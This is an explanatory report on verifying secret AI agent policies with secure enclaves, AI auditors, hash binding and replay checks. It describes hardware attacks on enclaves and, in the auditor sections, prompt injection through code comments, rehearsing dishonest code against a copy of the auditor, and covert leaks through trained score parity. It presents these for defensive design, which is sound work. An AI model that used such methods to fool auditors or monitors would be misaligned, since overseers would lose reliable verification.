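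The time a report arrives can also carry information. If a copy can choose any second in a 17-minute period to send its "yes", its choice adds another ten bits. The safe should therefore release all reports at a fixed time.

### Two trials with AI companies

OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops software for working with data without its owners having to hand it over, tried this in 2024 with the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) and Anthropic. According to *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, Anthropic provided GPT-2 as a stand-in for its own models, and the institute provided five rows of a biology dataset. The test ran in an enclave on Microsoft's cloud, with an AMD processor and an Nvidia H100 GPU.

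Both organizations reviewed and approved the evaluation code. The enclave ran it, sent the result to the researcher who had started the test, removed what was left, and shut down. The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on a call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, and people spent the rest agreeing on what to run.

The pilot showed that two organizations could agree on a computation and carry it out. But it didn't test whether they would trust an enclave with anything valuable, because GPT-2 and the dataset were both public. The researcher could also see the model's whole architecture, which a company would normally want to hide.

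In August 2026, Isaac, Messing and Lum announced a trial in which both sides had real secrets (*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). Google DeepMind wanted to protect the weights of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of its smaller models, and the evaluators their test questions, since a developer that sees them may train a model on them, even by accident. AVERI, an institute that evaluates AI systems, used questions from the industry group MLCommons on hazards such as cyberattacks and self-harm. No model had ever processed these questions. Singapore's AI Safety Institute brought its own questions about content that would be harmful in Singapore.

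According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators tested the model without seeing its weights, and Google DeepMind couldn't see the questions or the answers. Trask and colleagues don't report how the model scored, so the test is evidence that the procedure works in practice, but not that it produced more reliable results than ordinary testing.

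The protection was also weaker in practice than in theory. Gemini's software relies on Google's own functions, which were too difficult to replace for the trial, so AVERI couldn't inspect all of the code or check all of it against an approved list. AVERI went ahead knowing this. Outsiders also couldn't rebuild the operating system exactly, because the build requires private signing keys.

A more basic weakness is that the enclave ran in Google's cloud, and Google's services signed and checked the attestation. Trask and colleagues argue that an enclave is safe unless the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer conspire against the user. In this trial, however, the cloud provider also owned the model being tested, so the evaluators had to trust the company they were keeping secrets from. Google probably has far more to lose from a scandal than it could gain from seeing a few test questions,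 but an unknown company that hosted its own test would have less to lose.

The trial also used only one graphics chip. The largest models need many, and according to the report on the 2024 pilot by Trask and colleagues, the timing of messages between chips could reveal proprietary information about a model.

### When the mediator is also a player

Blockchain traders have a lot of experience with hosts that have their own interests. A blockchain is a shared ledger that many computers maintain and that can run programs to carry out agreements automatically. In *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices*, Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023) use blockchains to study what could go wrong when AI agents make binding commitments to each other.

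A trader on a blockchain commits to a trade by submitting a small program called a transaction. The block producer, which puts the transactions in order, can see them first. It can simulate the results of different orderings as often as it likes and add transactions of its own.

An exchange might hold $1,000 and 1,000 tokens and set its prices so that the two amounts always multiply to 1,000,000. If a trader pays $100, the exchange has $1,100 and must keep 909.1 tokens, so she gets 90.9. If the block producer sees her order before it executes, it can spend $100 first and take those 90.9 tokens. Her $100 then buys only 75.8 tokens and pushes the price up further. The block producer then sells its tokens back for $118 and makes $18.

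The trader can protect herself by refusing to accept fewer than 85 tokens, but the block producer can read this limit in her transaction and take just enough to leave her with 85. Her limit is private information, like the coffee retailer's price limit, and the block producer, as the mediator, profits from reading it.

Sun and colleagues conclude that unlimited simulation encourages cooperation but gives the mediator an unfair advantage over everyone else. An auctioneer has a similar advantage when the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid. If the bids are $100 and $60, the auctioneer can look at them, invent a bid of $99 and raise the price by $39.

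Sun and colleagues also expect bribery. Two owners who want to keep their policies private may ask a mediator to confirm what each policy does. One owner can then pay the mediator to lie, and no single agent could prove it. Punishing cheats afterwards often works when the possible gains are modest, but it fails when one success can be worth more than any penalty. Sun and colleagues mention incidents in which someone exploited such an imbalance in a commitment and caused a loss of $20 million.

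They recommend mediators that rely on cryptography and many independent computers instead of one trusted company. They add that researchers should consider how privacy tools slow a system down, what hardware these tools require and which contracts they can express.

Many in the industry have turned to sealed hardware. Allen and colleagues report that nearly half of the blocks on Ethereum, one of the largest blockchains, now come from systems that use trusted computing. One such system, BuilderNet, assembles blocks inside Intel enclaves so the companies running it can't read traders' orders. The mediator can still simulate everyone, but its owner can't profit from the results without breaking into the enclave.

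### Cheap attacks on expensive chips

In the autumn of 2025, researchers published three ways to break into enclaves with cheap equipment. All three require physical access to the machine. Two affect servers with DDR4 memory, and the third affects those with the newer DDR5. SGX, in the table, is an older Intel enclave that protects a single program instead of a whole virtual machine.

| Attack | Enclaves affected | Memory | Cost of equipment |
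|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | DDR4 | under $50 |
| WireTap | Intel SGX | DDR4 | about $1,000 |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | DDR5 | under $1,000 |

The details of Battering RAM and the cost of WireTap come from two 2025 reports by The Hacker News. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues note that earlier work put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000. They believe hobbyists could now carry out the attack with second-hand parts.

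TEE.fail can also extract the key a machine uses to sign its attestations. An attacker with this key can make an ordinary computer pass for an enclave running any program. The researchers used this to get past the attestation for Nvidia's graphics chips while running unprotected software. If the coffee supplier had such a key, it could send the retailer a false attestation that passes verification, receive the policy and keep it, because the program that was supposed to erase the policy would never run.

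Chuang and colleagues showed that blockchain systems were exposed in the same way. A dishonest BuilderNet operator could trade ahead of its users undetected, which the enclave was meant to prevent. In Secret Network, all the computers that validate transactions share one master key, so by breaking into a single enclave, the researchers could get the key and with it the whole network's confidential data.

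The manufacturers don't promise to stop such attacks. Intel repeats in *TEE.fail* (2025) that physical attacks of this kind are out of scope, and AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no countermeasures. Cybersecurity Help's *TEE.Fail attack exposes secrets in Intel and AMD secure enclaves* reported that Nvidia had acknowledged the problem and was preparing a statement. Intel also told the researchers that it can't fix the memory encryption in its current processors with an update. However, AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists updates from December 2025 against a different physical attack that AMD also considers out of scope.

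Another attack, Fabricked, became public in April 2026. Tom's Hardware reports that it lets a malicious host read the memory of AMD enclaves and forge attestations. Researchers at ETH Zurich had told AMD about it in August 2025, and AMD has released updates for three generations of processors. But an update can't protect a policy that somebody has already copied. An owner that lets a counterpart simulate its policy in an enclave is therefore assuming that nobody has secretly found such a flaw.

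A host may also learn something without reading the memory. AMD's *TDXRay* describes research that tracked which parts of its memory an Intel enclave was using. If a retailer's agent used one part when it kept an order and another when it canceled, the host could tell the two decisions apart. AMD considers such leaks known and out of scope, and advises developers to write programs whose behavior doesn't depend on the secret. The simulator would then have to do the same work whether the agent kept or canceled the order, much as a program does when it runs on encrypted data.

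### When the counterpart owns the machine

The manufacturers' position makes sense for their usual customers. A cloud provider guards its buildings, earns its money from customers' trust and rarely has a use for a customer's secrets. The coffee supplier, however, would have a use for the retailer's secrets. If it ran the enclave on its own premises, it would also have physical access, control of the operating system and as much time as it wanted. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes TEE.fail as a three-minute attack.

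The fall in the price of equipment can also make an attack worthwhile for a smaller gain. Suppose the supplier could use the retailer's price limit to charge 10 cents more per kilo. On 1,000 sacks of 60 kilos each, it would gain $6,000. That wouldn't justify spending $170,000 on an attack, but it would easily justify spending $1,000 if the supplier had the necessary skills.

One remedy is to rent the machine from a cloud provider that has no stake in the deal, but a standard attestation doesn't prove where a chip is. A supplier that had extracted a key from a machine on its own premises could pretend to be the cloud provider. Chuang and colleagues therefore recommend that users check that the hardware is in a secure data center, or accept only particular processors known to be in one. Several blockchain projects are introducing such checks.

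A neutral host is also easier to trust than a software auditor, which would accumulate its clients' secrets. The host doesn't need to read anything and would have to break into its own hardware to do so. Each enclave erases its contents, so there is no archive for a thief to steal. An employee might still take a bribe. A coffee company's price limit is probably not worth a large enough bribe, but the weights of a leading AI model might be.

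The firms could also use hardware from several manufacturers. Suppose an attacker has a 5% chance of breaking into an Intel enclave and an independent 5% chance of breaking into an AMD enclave. If the firms run the simulation on both and accept the verdict only if the two agree, the attacker's chance of forging it falls to 0.25%. But each machine now holds a full copy of both policies, so the chance of a leak rises to 9.75%.

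To protect the policies as well, the firms could give each machine only a random share of them, so an attacker would have to break into both machines. But the machines would then need secure multi-party computation, which is too slow for long answers from a large model. The 0.25% figure is also too optimistic, because the two chances aren't independent. TEE.fail, for example, worked against both Intel and AMD.

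Whether the remaining risk is worth taking depends on the deal. At $8 a kilo, the retailer's 10% discount on 60,000 kilos is worth $48,000. If a leak of its policy would cost it $480,000, it should agree to the simulation only if the chance of a leak is below 10%. The retailer may well believe the chance is that low in a neutral data center, but it has little reason to believe so for a machine in the supplier's office. If a small separate program decides whether to cancel orders, the retailer can also reduce its potential loss by loading only that program into the enclave and keeping its trained weights on its own machines.

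## AI inspectors and negotiators inside the enclave

Alice still needs someone to judge whether Bobble's assistant would invest her savings honestly, because no formula can tell a corrupt purchase from an unlucky one. A language model might be able to do this, since it can read the assistant's code and instructions, flag anything suspicious, and answer questions in ordinary language. Unlike a human expert, it can work inside an enclave that erases everything except the model's report.

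A fixed set of tests can't replace this kind of judgment, because whoever writes the tests has to guess what will matter. *NDAI* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a buyer who wants a forklift. She buys an elephant, because the only proof she gets is that the item can lift 10,000 pounds and uses very little gasoline. An inspector that could see the item would have known what else to ask.

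### Arrow's disclosure paradox

In 1962 the economist Kenneth Arrow described a problem with selling information. A buyer can't tell what a secret is worth until she has seen it, and once she has seen it, she no longer needs to pay. Stephenson and colleagues give the example of John Harrison, the English clockmaker who solved the problem of finding longitude at sea. After showing his clock to the officials in charge of the reward, he spent decades trying to collect the money. They also cite a study of 1,600 start-ups, which concluded that many deals with investors never happen, possibly because founders fear imitation.

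The owner of a policy has a similar problem. The coffee supplier won't offer its discount until it has checked the retailer's agent, but if the check reveals the agent's price limit, the supplier can charge that price.

### How an NDAI agreement works

The name NDAI combines AI with NDA, short for non-disclosure agreement. In the model, a seller has an invention whose value only the seller knows. The buyer, an investor, knows only that all values up to some maximum are equally likely. The seller could develop the invention alone but would then earn only a fraction *a* of its value. Both sides know this fraction.

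Without an enclave, the seller decides how much of the invention to disclose, and the buyer then either pays for that part or takes it for free. Taking it is always cheaper, so the seller discloses nothing. If the invention is worth $500,000 and the seller alone can earn a fraction *a* = 0.2 of that value, the seller earns $100,000 and the buyer gets nothing.

With an enclave, the sale has five steps:

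1. The seller learns the invention's value.
2. Both sides decide whether to send AI agents into the enclave. If either refuses, they are back in the situation without one.
3. The buyer gives its agent a budget, and the seller gives its agent the invention.
4. The seller's agent shows the invention to the buyer's agent, and the two bargain over the price.
5. If both accept, the enclave releases the invention to the buyer and the money to the seller. If either walks away, the enclave deletes everything.

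The agents split the gain from trade equally. For an invention worth *v*, the gain is *v* − *av*, because the seller gives up the *av* it could have earned alone. The price is therefore

*av* + (*v* − *av*)/2 = *v*(1 + *a*)/2.

With *a* = 0.2, the price is 60% of the value, so the seller of the $500,000 invention gets $300,000 and the buyer keeps $200,000. Each is $200,000 better off than without the enclave. Stephenson and colleagues prove that if the enclave is secure and the agents make no mistakes, the only equilibrium outcome is full disclosure and a sale at this price. The seller has no reason to withhold anything, because the price rises with the value disclosed.

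### When the agents make mistakes

Real agents will sometimes misjudge the price. Suppose the buyer's agent misses the right price by a random amount, equally likely to be anything up to some limit in either direction. The seller's agent refuses if the offer is too low, and if it is too high, the buyer overpays, but never by more than the budget allows.

The table applies the paper's model to inventions worth up to $1 million, again with *a* = 0.2. The $600,000 budget is the right price for an invention worth the full $1 million.

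| Largest error in either direction | Buyer's average gain, no budget limit | Buyer's average gain, $600,000 budget |
|---|---|---|
| None | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| $200,000 | $50,000 | $56,000 |
| $400,000 | $0 | $22,000 |
| $600,000 | −$50,000 | $0 |
| $1.2 million | −$200,000 | −$25,000 |

The budget lets the buyer tolerate errors of up to $600,000 instead of $400,000. At the largest errors Stephenson and colleagues consider (last row), the buyer would gain only if the seller, acting alone, could earn less than one-eleventh of the invention's value.

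In Stephenson and colleagues' model, half of the errors are offers below the right price. The seller's agent rejects all of them, so half of the deals fail however small the errors are. This is less encouraging than their conclusion that the arrangement preserves most of the gains even with seriously flawed agents. The buyer can fix this if the errors are small. If they never exceed $10,000 and the buyer's agent aims $10,000 above the right price, every deal goes through, and the buyer gains about $190,000 on average instead of $98,000.

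The model also assumes that the buyer's agent can judge an invention's worth. Mistaking a worthless invention for a brilliant one is a much bigger error than being slightly off on the price.

### When the enclave isn't secure

Stephenson and colleagues suggest protecting valuable secrets by splitting them among enclaves run by different companies. In their example, three of five companies would have to conspire to read a secret. They would have about a 4.4% chance of being caught, in which case each would lose a business worth $7.5 billion. For a secret worth *v*, conspiring pays if 0.956 × *v*/3 is more than 0.044 × $7.5 billion. Secrets worth up to about $1 billion are therefore safe. The seller of a more valuable invention could disclose only part of it, and both sides would still gain.

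The researchers call these assumptions somewhat ad hoc. The calculation also covers only companies with a large business to lose, so it doesn't apply to a coffee supplier that keeps the enclave in its own office and buys $1,000 of equipment to break into it.

### From selling an invention to showing a policy

The buyer of an invention receives the secret if the deal succeeds. The coffee retailer never wants to hand over its policy, so its enclave should delete the policy whether or not the deal succeeds, and release only the verdict or a signed contract. The sale of an invention also ends once the money and the invention change hands, whereas the supplier has to rely on the retailer's agent for a year.

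The main result still applies. If they don't reach an agreement, the retailer buys coffee without the discount and the supplier sells it without the commitment to 1,000 sacks. If inspection lets them agree on something better and the supplier can't keep what its inspector sees, both have a reason to send their agents into the enclave.

Negotiating inside the enclave is harder than inspecting, because the agreed price can reveal a secret even after the enclave has deleted it. Suppose the retailer tells its agent to pay at most $9.50 per kilo, the supplier tells its agent that the coffee costs $8.00, and the agents split the difference at $8.75. The supplier knows its own cost and how the agents set the price, so it can work out that the retailer's limit was $9.50.

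The retailer also has a reason to lie to its own agent. If it claimed a limit of $8.50, it would pay only $8.25. In the NDAI model, the seller can't gain by exaggerating, because the buyer's agent examines the invention directly. But a price limit, like the machine seller's minimum price, is only what the owner tells its agent.

### An auditor that gives one-word answers

*Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) describes a system for inspecting private files, and it could work for the two coffee firms. The retailer keeps its files on its own machine. The auditor, a language model in an enclave, examines them and answers the supplier's questions. The supplier's own language model breaks a broad question, such as whether the agent keeps its orders, into many narrow ones.

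Before the audit, the retailer gives the auditor a list with the hash of every file, so the retailer can't change a file after seeing what the auditor is interested in. The auditor has tools to list the files, read one, or search them all. Each request and reply goes into a hash chain, where every new hash also covers the previous one, so nobody can alter an entry without changing all the later hashes.

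The supplier gets one of four answers to each question: true, false, unsure or error. The auditor and the retailer sign a record that ties each answer to the hash chain. The auditor also writes a full explanation and encrypts it so that only the retailer can read it. The retailer could later use this explanation in court to show how the auditor reached its conclusion.

The auditor can run a small open model, such as one with 8 billion weights, inside the enclave. It can also use a stronger commercial model over the internet, but then the provider sees whatever the auditor sends. The retailer can choose a provider it already has a confidentiality agreement with. Rowstron calls this a significant compromise but expects providers to offer their best models inside enclaves soon.

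Some of the technology for this exists. *OpenPcc* (2026) presents open-source software that serves a model with 8 billion weights from sealed processors and graphics chips. Excluding the overhead of the sealed hardware itself, the software adds less than 10% to the graphics chip's time per request. Google DeepMind's double-blind trial showed that a company can run a proprietary model in an enclave.

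### How well the auditor judged 21 codebases

Rowstron tested the system on 21 computer science projects that had published both a paper and its code. The tests ran on ordinary hardware instead of in an enclave. The auditor used a remote model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, so the results don't show how well a small local model would do. Each audit covered five questions and took between 20 and 85 minutes.

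The first two questions were whether the code implemented the paper and whether there was good evidence that it had produced the paper's results. The answer was yes in 37 of 42 cases, and Rowstron's own inspection suggested that the five exceptions were justified. When he gave the questioning model the wrong paper for each project, all 42 answers changed to no or stayed no.

The other three questions were about the code alone: whether it was complete and tested, whether it was production or prototype quality, and whether its cryptography was correct. The wrong paper shouldn't have affected these answers, but 18 of 63 changed, including 8 of the 21 on cryptography. Rowstron considers the changed answers borderline cases.

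He also had Gemini CLI, a coding tool with full access to the papers and the code, review the original answers. It disputed the answer or the reasons for it in 11 of the 105 cases. In one project that the auditor had rated complete, it found only empty skeletons in the source files. In another, it found no trace of the insecure cryptography that the auditor had reported. The tool used the same Gemini model as the auditor, so it may have missed some of the same mistakes.

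The auditor was better at comparing code with a description than at judging whether code was good. In an audit of Rowstron's own project, it noticed that the paper described a limit on the number of questions, but the code didn't yet include one. The supplier should therefore ask whether any part of the agent can cancel a discounted order, rather than whether the agent is trustworthy.

An auditor can read the retailer's instructions and ordinary code this way, but not the trained weights. It would have to run the agent to test those, and Rowstron suggests adding the ability to do so. The auditor could then design its tests around what it had read. If the instructions had a special rule for weeks when stock runs low, it could test offers in those weeks instead of drawing 299 situations at random.

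### A score attached to a hash

Rowstron's system requires a new audit for every counterpart. A company like Bobble, which might have thousands of customers, would prefer to be audited once. Allen and colleagues describe audits in which a language model in an enclave reads an agent's private code and gives the agent a reputation score that takes into account known vulnerabilities, unsafe dependencies and backdoors.

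The method comes from *πCreds* (Breckenridge, Fábrega and colleagues, 2026). Bobble would send its code to an enclave that runs a public auditing program with a fixed set of instructions. The enclave returns the model's report, a hash of the code and an attestation. Bobble can publish all three, because the hash doesn't reveal the code. When Alice later uses the assistant, the assistant's own enclave reports the hash of the code it is running, and she relies on the report only if this hash matches the published one.

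Breckenridge and colleagues tried this on a toy web server. The model found an access key written directly into the code and a flaw that would let an attacker slip commands into the database. Both are well-known mistakes that programmers make by accident. The researchers leave attacks on such audits to future work, and Allen and colleagues list the audits' reliability when an owner deliberately hides a backdoor as an open question.

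### Code written to pass the audit

The retailer could try prompt injection by putting a comment in its code that tells the auditor to ignore errors. Rowstron doesn't claim to prevent this, because the auditor can't judge files without reading them. But the retailer has to sign the hash chain, which covers every file the auditor read, so it would be signing evidence of the injection. The supplier can also ask the auditor whether the files contain such instructions.

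This may deter a retailer that the supplier could sue, but it would do little to deter Bobble, which Alice can't sue. The owner also keeps the detailed records, so the victim would first have to suspect the trick and then get a court to order their release.

A more careful cheat would give the auditor no instructions and make the theft look like an ordinary bug. It could also practice against a copy of the auditor's model. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) proposes language models as trusted third parties but warns that attackers can prepare against an open model offline. If one dishonest version of the code in a hundred fools the auditor, an owner with its own copy of the model can try 299 versions and have a 95% chance of finding one that passes.

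Breckenridge and colleagues tested a similar manipulation with a model that rated shoppers' expertise from their real Amazon purchases. Modest spending on extra purchases noticeably changed the score. Shoppers have to pay for those purchases, but a software owner can rewrite its code for almost nothing.

The code's owner could practice fooling the AI auditor in advance. The two sides can make this harder by using a model whose weights aren't public, or by choosing the auditor at random from several models after the owner has committed to its code. The first option requires trusting the company that owns the model. The second works only if code that fools one model doesn't usually fool the others.

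### How often the auditor has to be right

Alice can deter theft with an imperfect auditor. Bobble would earn $25,000 by working honestly and $150,000 by stealing. If Alice hires only an assistant that passes the audit, stealing earns Bobble no more on average than honesty as long as the auditor catches at least five out of six dishonest assistants. If the auditor also rejects one in ten honest assistants, honesty earns Bobble only $22,500 on average, and the auditor has to catch at least 85% of the dishonest ones.

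An 85% detection rate isn't enough if Bobble can keep trying. With three independent attempts, a dishonest assistant has a 39% chance of passing at least once, and Bobble could publish only the successful audit. Bobble might not need to change the code between attempts, since some of the answers in Rowstron's tests changed when he repeated the audit. Alice would need to know how many audits Bobble had requested. If Bobble has practiced on a copy of the auditor, it may already know that its dishonest assistant will pass, so the auditor's average success rate doesn't protect Alice.

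Shumailov and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 Flash, a 2024 model, to check whether every two neighboring points had different colors in each of 1,000 random networks. It was right only 35% of the time, but it did better at writing a program to do the check. Current models are much stronger, but an auditor should still avoid such errors by running an ordinary program whenever a question has an exact answer.

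### What a verdict gives away

Rowstron suggests limiting the supplier to about 40 questions. With four possible answers to each, the supplier can learn at most 80 bits. That's far too few to copy a model or recover a 256-bit encryption key, but enough to reveal the retailer's price limit, which takes only ten bits. Allowing far fewer questions would interfere with honest audits, which used between 23 and 54 in the main test.

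The firms therefore also have to control what the supplier asks. Rowstron mentions that the retailer could approve each question before the auditor answers it. The retailer would allow a question about canceled orders and refuse one about whether the agent would pay $10.12. In Breckenridge and colleagues' system, the questions are fixed in advance, so a customer can't use one answer to choose the next question.

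Approving the questions isn't enough if the supplier has trained the auditor. Breckenridge and colleagues describe how a model that gives numerical scores could leak a secret. The attacker trains it on examples in which the score is even if the secret fact is true and odd if it is false. Each score needs to change by at most one point, so it still looks reasonable. A supplier could use this to learn whether the retailer's price limit is above $10 while appearing to ask only about reliability.

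Such leaks are harder to hide in a true-or-false answer, because changing the answer usually makes it wrong. Breckenridge and colleagues found that requiring plausible answers substantially limited the attack in their tests, but they expect more open-ended reports to be more vulnerable. The retailer should therefore accept a one-word verdict from a model that the supplier hasn't trained, but refuse to release a written report.

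### Whose model inspects

The supplier, conversely, worries that a model chosen by the retailer might overlook the retailer's tricks. Shumailov and colleagues say that both sides should ideally agree on the model, its instructions, and what information it may receive and report. A public model that neither firm has trained is the obvious choice, but either firm can practice against it, and it may be a weaker judge than the best commercial models.

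Each firm could also bring its own auditor, as in Hanson's spur safes. The supplier would then trust its auditor's judgment, and the retailer would rely on the enclave to let only one word out. But the supplier's auditor could use that word to answer a question the retailer hadn't approved, so the retailer would have to accept leaking one bit of information per audit.

An outside auditor might not need to see the data. *When Safety Checks Become Privacy Risks* (2026) describes SealCall, which lets a remote service check an AI agent's actions in encrypted form while the user's side keeps the readable data and makes the final decision. But the service only calculates how similar encrypted descriptions are, which is much simpler than reading an unfamiliar program and deciding whether it is honest.

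The firms can avoid the dispute if the code that matters isn't secret. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) proposes a sealed relay for requests to language models, with public code short enough for users or their own coding agents to check. According to the paper, such a review can't rule out a malicious author. If the retailer publishes only the small program that blocks cancellations, the supplier can inspect it with any model, as often as it likes.

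## Proving that the policy examined is the policy that acts

Suppose an AI auditor reads the coffee retailer's agent inside an enclave and reports that it never cancels a discounted order. The retailer can still run a different agent the next morning. A test, proof or audit covers only the policy the owner presented, but the supplier has to deal with whatever policy the owner runs. If the owner can switch policies unnoticed, it can make what Duclaux and colleagues call undetectable deviations, and the check achieves nothing.

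Some owners have reportedly interfered with their agents in this way. Grigor and colleagues cite developers who impersonated their own supposedly autonomous AI agents to make money, and others who allegedly manipulated an agent's output to advertise cryptocurrency tokens or authorize salary payments.

Secrecy makes it harder for the supplier to notice if the retailer's agent has switched policies after the examination. With a full copy of the agent, the supplier could rerun the copy whenever the retailer cancels an order and see whether the copy cancels too. A supplier that has only a verdict has nothing to compare the live agent with, so it needs binding, the assurance that the policy examined is the policy that later acts.

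### From the verdict to the running agent

Allen and colleagues explain why neither zero-knowledge proofs nor attestation is enough alone when the code is secret. A zero-knowledge proof can show that a file has some property, but not that the owner's server is running that file. Attestation gives the hash of the program an enclave is running, but the supplier can't work out from that hash how code it has never seen behaves.

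Their solution is to attach the auditor's verdict to the hash, as in the audit that Bobble could publish for all its customers. The supplier relies on the verdict only if the live agent's enclave attests to the same hash. This chain has four links, and a dishonest retailer could attack each of them:

1. **Code to verdict.** The retailer writes code that hides a backdoor from the auditor. The hash then correctly identifies a dishonest program.
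2. **Verdict to hash.** The retailer shows the auditor clean source code and supplies the hash of another program. To prevent this, the auditor's enclave has to compute the hash itself. If the live enclave runs a compiled version, which has a different hash, the auditor's enclave also has to do the compiling.
3. **Hash to running enclave.** The retailer reuses an attestation from last month, when it was still running the audited program. A fresh random number prevents this, but it doesn't help if the retailer has extracted the chip's signing key or the manufacturer kept a copy.
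4. **Running enclave to action.** The retailer keeps the audited agent running in an enclave for show and cancels orders from an ordinary computer. The supplier therefore has to reject any message that lacks a signature from the enclave's own key.

The last link is strongest when a third party enforces it. Alice could tell her bank to move her savings only on instructions signed by the enclave that runs Bobble's assistant. If Bobble also had her bank password, it could steal the money without the assistant. In the coffee trade, the two firms can agree that an unsigned cancellation is void, but that wouldn't physically stop the retailer from turning the truck away.

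By design, any change to the code changes its hash, so an audit of one version does not cover the next. If the retailer fixes a bug, the agent needs a new audit before the supplier can rely on it again. The old verdict remains valid for the old version. If someone discovers a flaw in that version, the retailer could go back to it and exploit the flaw, unless the auditor can revoke the verdict.

### What a code hash leaves out

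A hash covers only the files that go into it, but an agent's behavior also depends on its instructions, its memory and the tools it can use. The retailer could leave the program unchanged and add an instruction to cancel whenever prices fall, or fill the agent's memory with false reports of moldy coffee.

*Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) focuses on tools, which many agents now acquire while running. In one example, an agent certified to write and test code gets a web browser from a plugin marketplace. The agent's own program hasn't changed, so a certificate based on its hash stays valid. In another, an attacker replaces one of the agent's tools with a different program that has the same name and version number.

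Zhou proposes a certificate that names the agent's model and contains a hash of its complete list of tools, including each tool's version, permissions and code hash. Whenever the agent asks for access to something protected, the verifier recomputes the hash from the agent's current tools and refuses access if the hash has changed. A person or organization then has to approve the new list.

This has two gaps. For a closed-source tool, the list contains only a hash of the public description, so the tool's maker can change what the tool does without changing the hash. The hash also excludes memory and users' instructions, because these change with every conversation. Zhou reasons that tools determine which actions are possible, while the context determines which the agent chooses. But the coffee supplier already knows that the retailer's agent can cancel orders. It wants to know whether the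 agent will cancel, and that depends on the context.

The retailer can close part of the second gap by including its standing instructions in the audited files. It can't freeze the agent's memory, since the agent has to keep track of deliveries. But Zhou's system also keeps a log of all exchanges, each signed by both sides. The firms could limit the agent's memory to such a log, so the retailer couldn't invent a moldy delivery.

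These checks add about 0.6 milliseconds to a tool call that normally takes 50 to 500. In a test with five cooperating agents that used real Claude models, the checks took about 10 milliseconds of a one-minute run. They caught all seven staged attacks and raised no false alarms in 90 clean runs. Zhou, who works at Genupixel, designed both the attacks and the defenses, so the test shows that the checks work as intended but provides little evidence about attackers who adapt to them.

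The tool list may be a secret, because it shows how the owner's business works. Zhou therefore also tested a type of signature that lets an agent prove it has a valid certificate while revealing only parts of it. Checking this proof takes 13.8 milliseconds, compared with 0.1 milliseconds for the ordinary certificate.

### Agents that rent their model

Many agents are small programs that send prompts to a model on another company's servers. The retailer can run the program in its own enclave, but it can't produce an attestation for a model it doesn't host. Grigor and colleagues' system, VET, instead proves what the other company's server replied.

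VET gives each agent an identity document that lists its model and tools and explains how to check each one. When the agent calls its model, the agent's owner and a notary must set up and run the encrypted connection together, but only the owner can read what passes through it. The notary then signs a record of the exchange. The owner can show the model's answer to a counterpart and black out the rest, such as the owner's password for the service or the agent's secret instructions.

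But if the retailer blacks out the instructions, the supplier can't see whether they have changed since the audit. The retailer would also have to prove that the hidden text matches the instructions the auditor read, for example with a zero-knowledge proof about a cryptographic commitment to them.

The researchers measured how long short messages took with and without a notary.

| Model | Without notary | First message with notary | 32nd message with notary |
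|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.2 s | 3.3 s | 7.3 s |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.8 s | 2.5 s | 6.6 s |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.6 s | 5.3 s | 8.9 s |
| Mistral 3B | 0.8 s | 1.3 s | 5.9 s |
| Mistral 8B | 0.9 s | 1.6 s | 6.0 s |

The overhead is typically less than a factor of three early in a conversation, but by the 32nd message the factor ranges from 1.9 to 7.9 because each call resends the whole conversation. Agents can reduce this by summarizing older messages.

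Routing the calls through an enclave that records them adds less overhead, at most 18% in the same tests. But the enclave handles everything in readable form, so a break-in would expose the owner's secrets. The researchers combined the two methods in a trading agent. The agent fetched public market data through an enclave and used the notary for its decisions, which came from Claude Haiku 4.5. Each proven decision took 5.8 seconds on average, which is fast enough for everyday purchases.

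VET assumes that the company serving the model is honest. The notary's record shows that a reply came from that company's server, but not which weights produced it. If the company replaces the model but keeps the same name, the retailer's policy changes, possibly without either firm noticing.

The retailer can also choose which replies to show. Suppose the model recommends canceling an order in 10% of runs. A retailer that wants to cancel can keep asking until it gets that recommendation, which takes ten attempts on average, and then present the reply with a valid proof. Grigor and colleagues acknowledge this problem and that an owner could also reuse old proofs. The supplier can prevent reuse by requiring a fresh random number in each request, but that doesn't stop the retailer from asking the model again. The notary could number the retailer's calls so the supplier would notice if some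 were missing.

### One check or a proof for every action

If the whole chain from verdict to action holds, one audit is enough until the hash changes. After the audit, the supplier only has to check the enclave's signature on each message, which took about 33 microseconds in Zhou's tests. Without binding, the supplier has to check the actions themselves.

Zhou suggests doing this by replay. The agent records a commitment to each input and output as it works, and an examiner later reruns the declared model on a sample of the inputs and compares the outputs. If *n* randomly chosen checks all pass, the examiner can be 99% confident that the live agent departs from the declared model in at most

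1 − 0.01^(1/*n*)

of all cases. That is about 9% for 50 checks and 0.9% for 500. The sample comes from the agent's real work, so the retailer can't pass by behaving well only in tests.

Replay is better at catching repeated cheating than at catching a single large theft. A retailer that cancels one order in ten would probably be caught within a few dozen checks. Bobble's assistant needs to steal only once, and by the time an examiner replays the transfer, the money is gone. Alice therefore needs the proof before the bank pays.

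Replay also requires a model that gives the same answer twice. Zhou asked nine models the same questions repeatedly, with random sampling turned off, and compared the answers character by character. Claude Haiku 4.5's answers matched each other 98.7% on average, but Kimi K2.5's matched only 16.9%. Answers from different models matched 11.4% on average, so an examiner could easily tell whether Haiku had written an answer but could hardly distinguish Kimi from another model this way.

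Zhou also secretly retrained three small open models to misbehave, and replay detected the substitution at least 90% of the time in every setup. But the retrained models answered even ordinary questions very differently from the originals. Zhou leaves open how well replay would detect a model trained to imitate the original closely.

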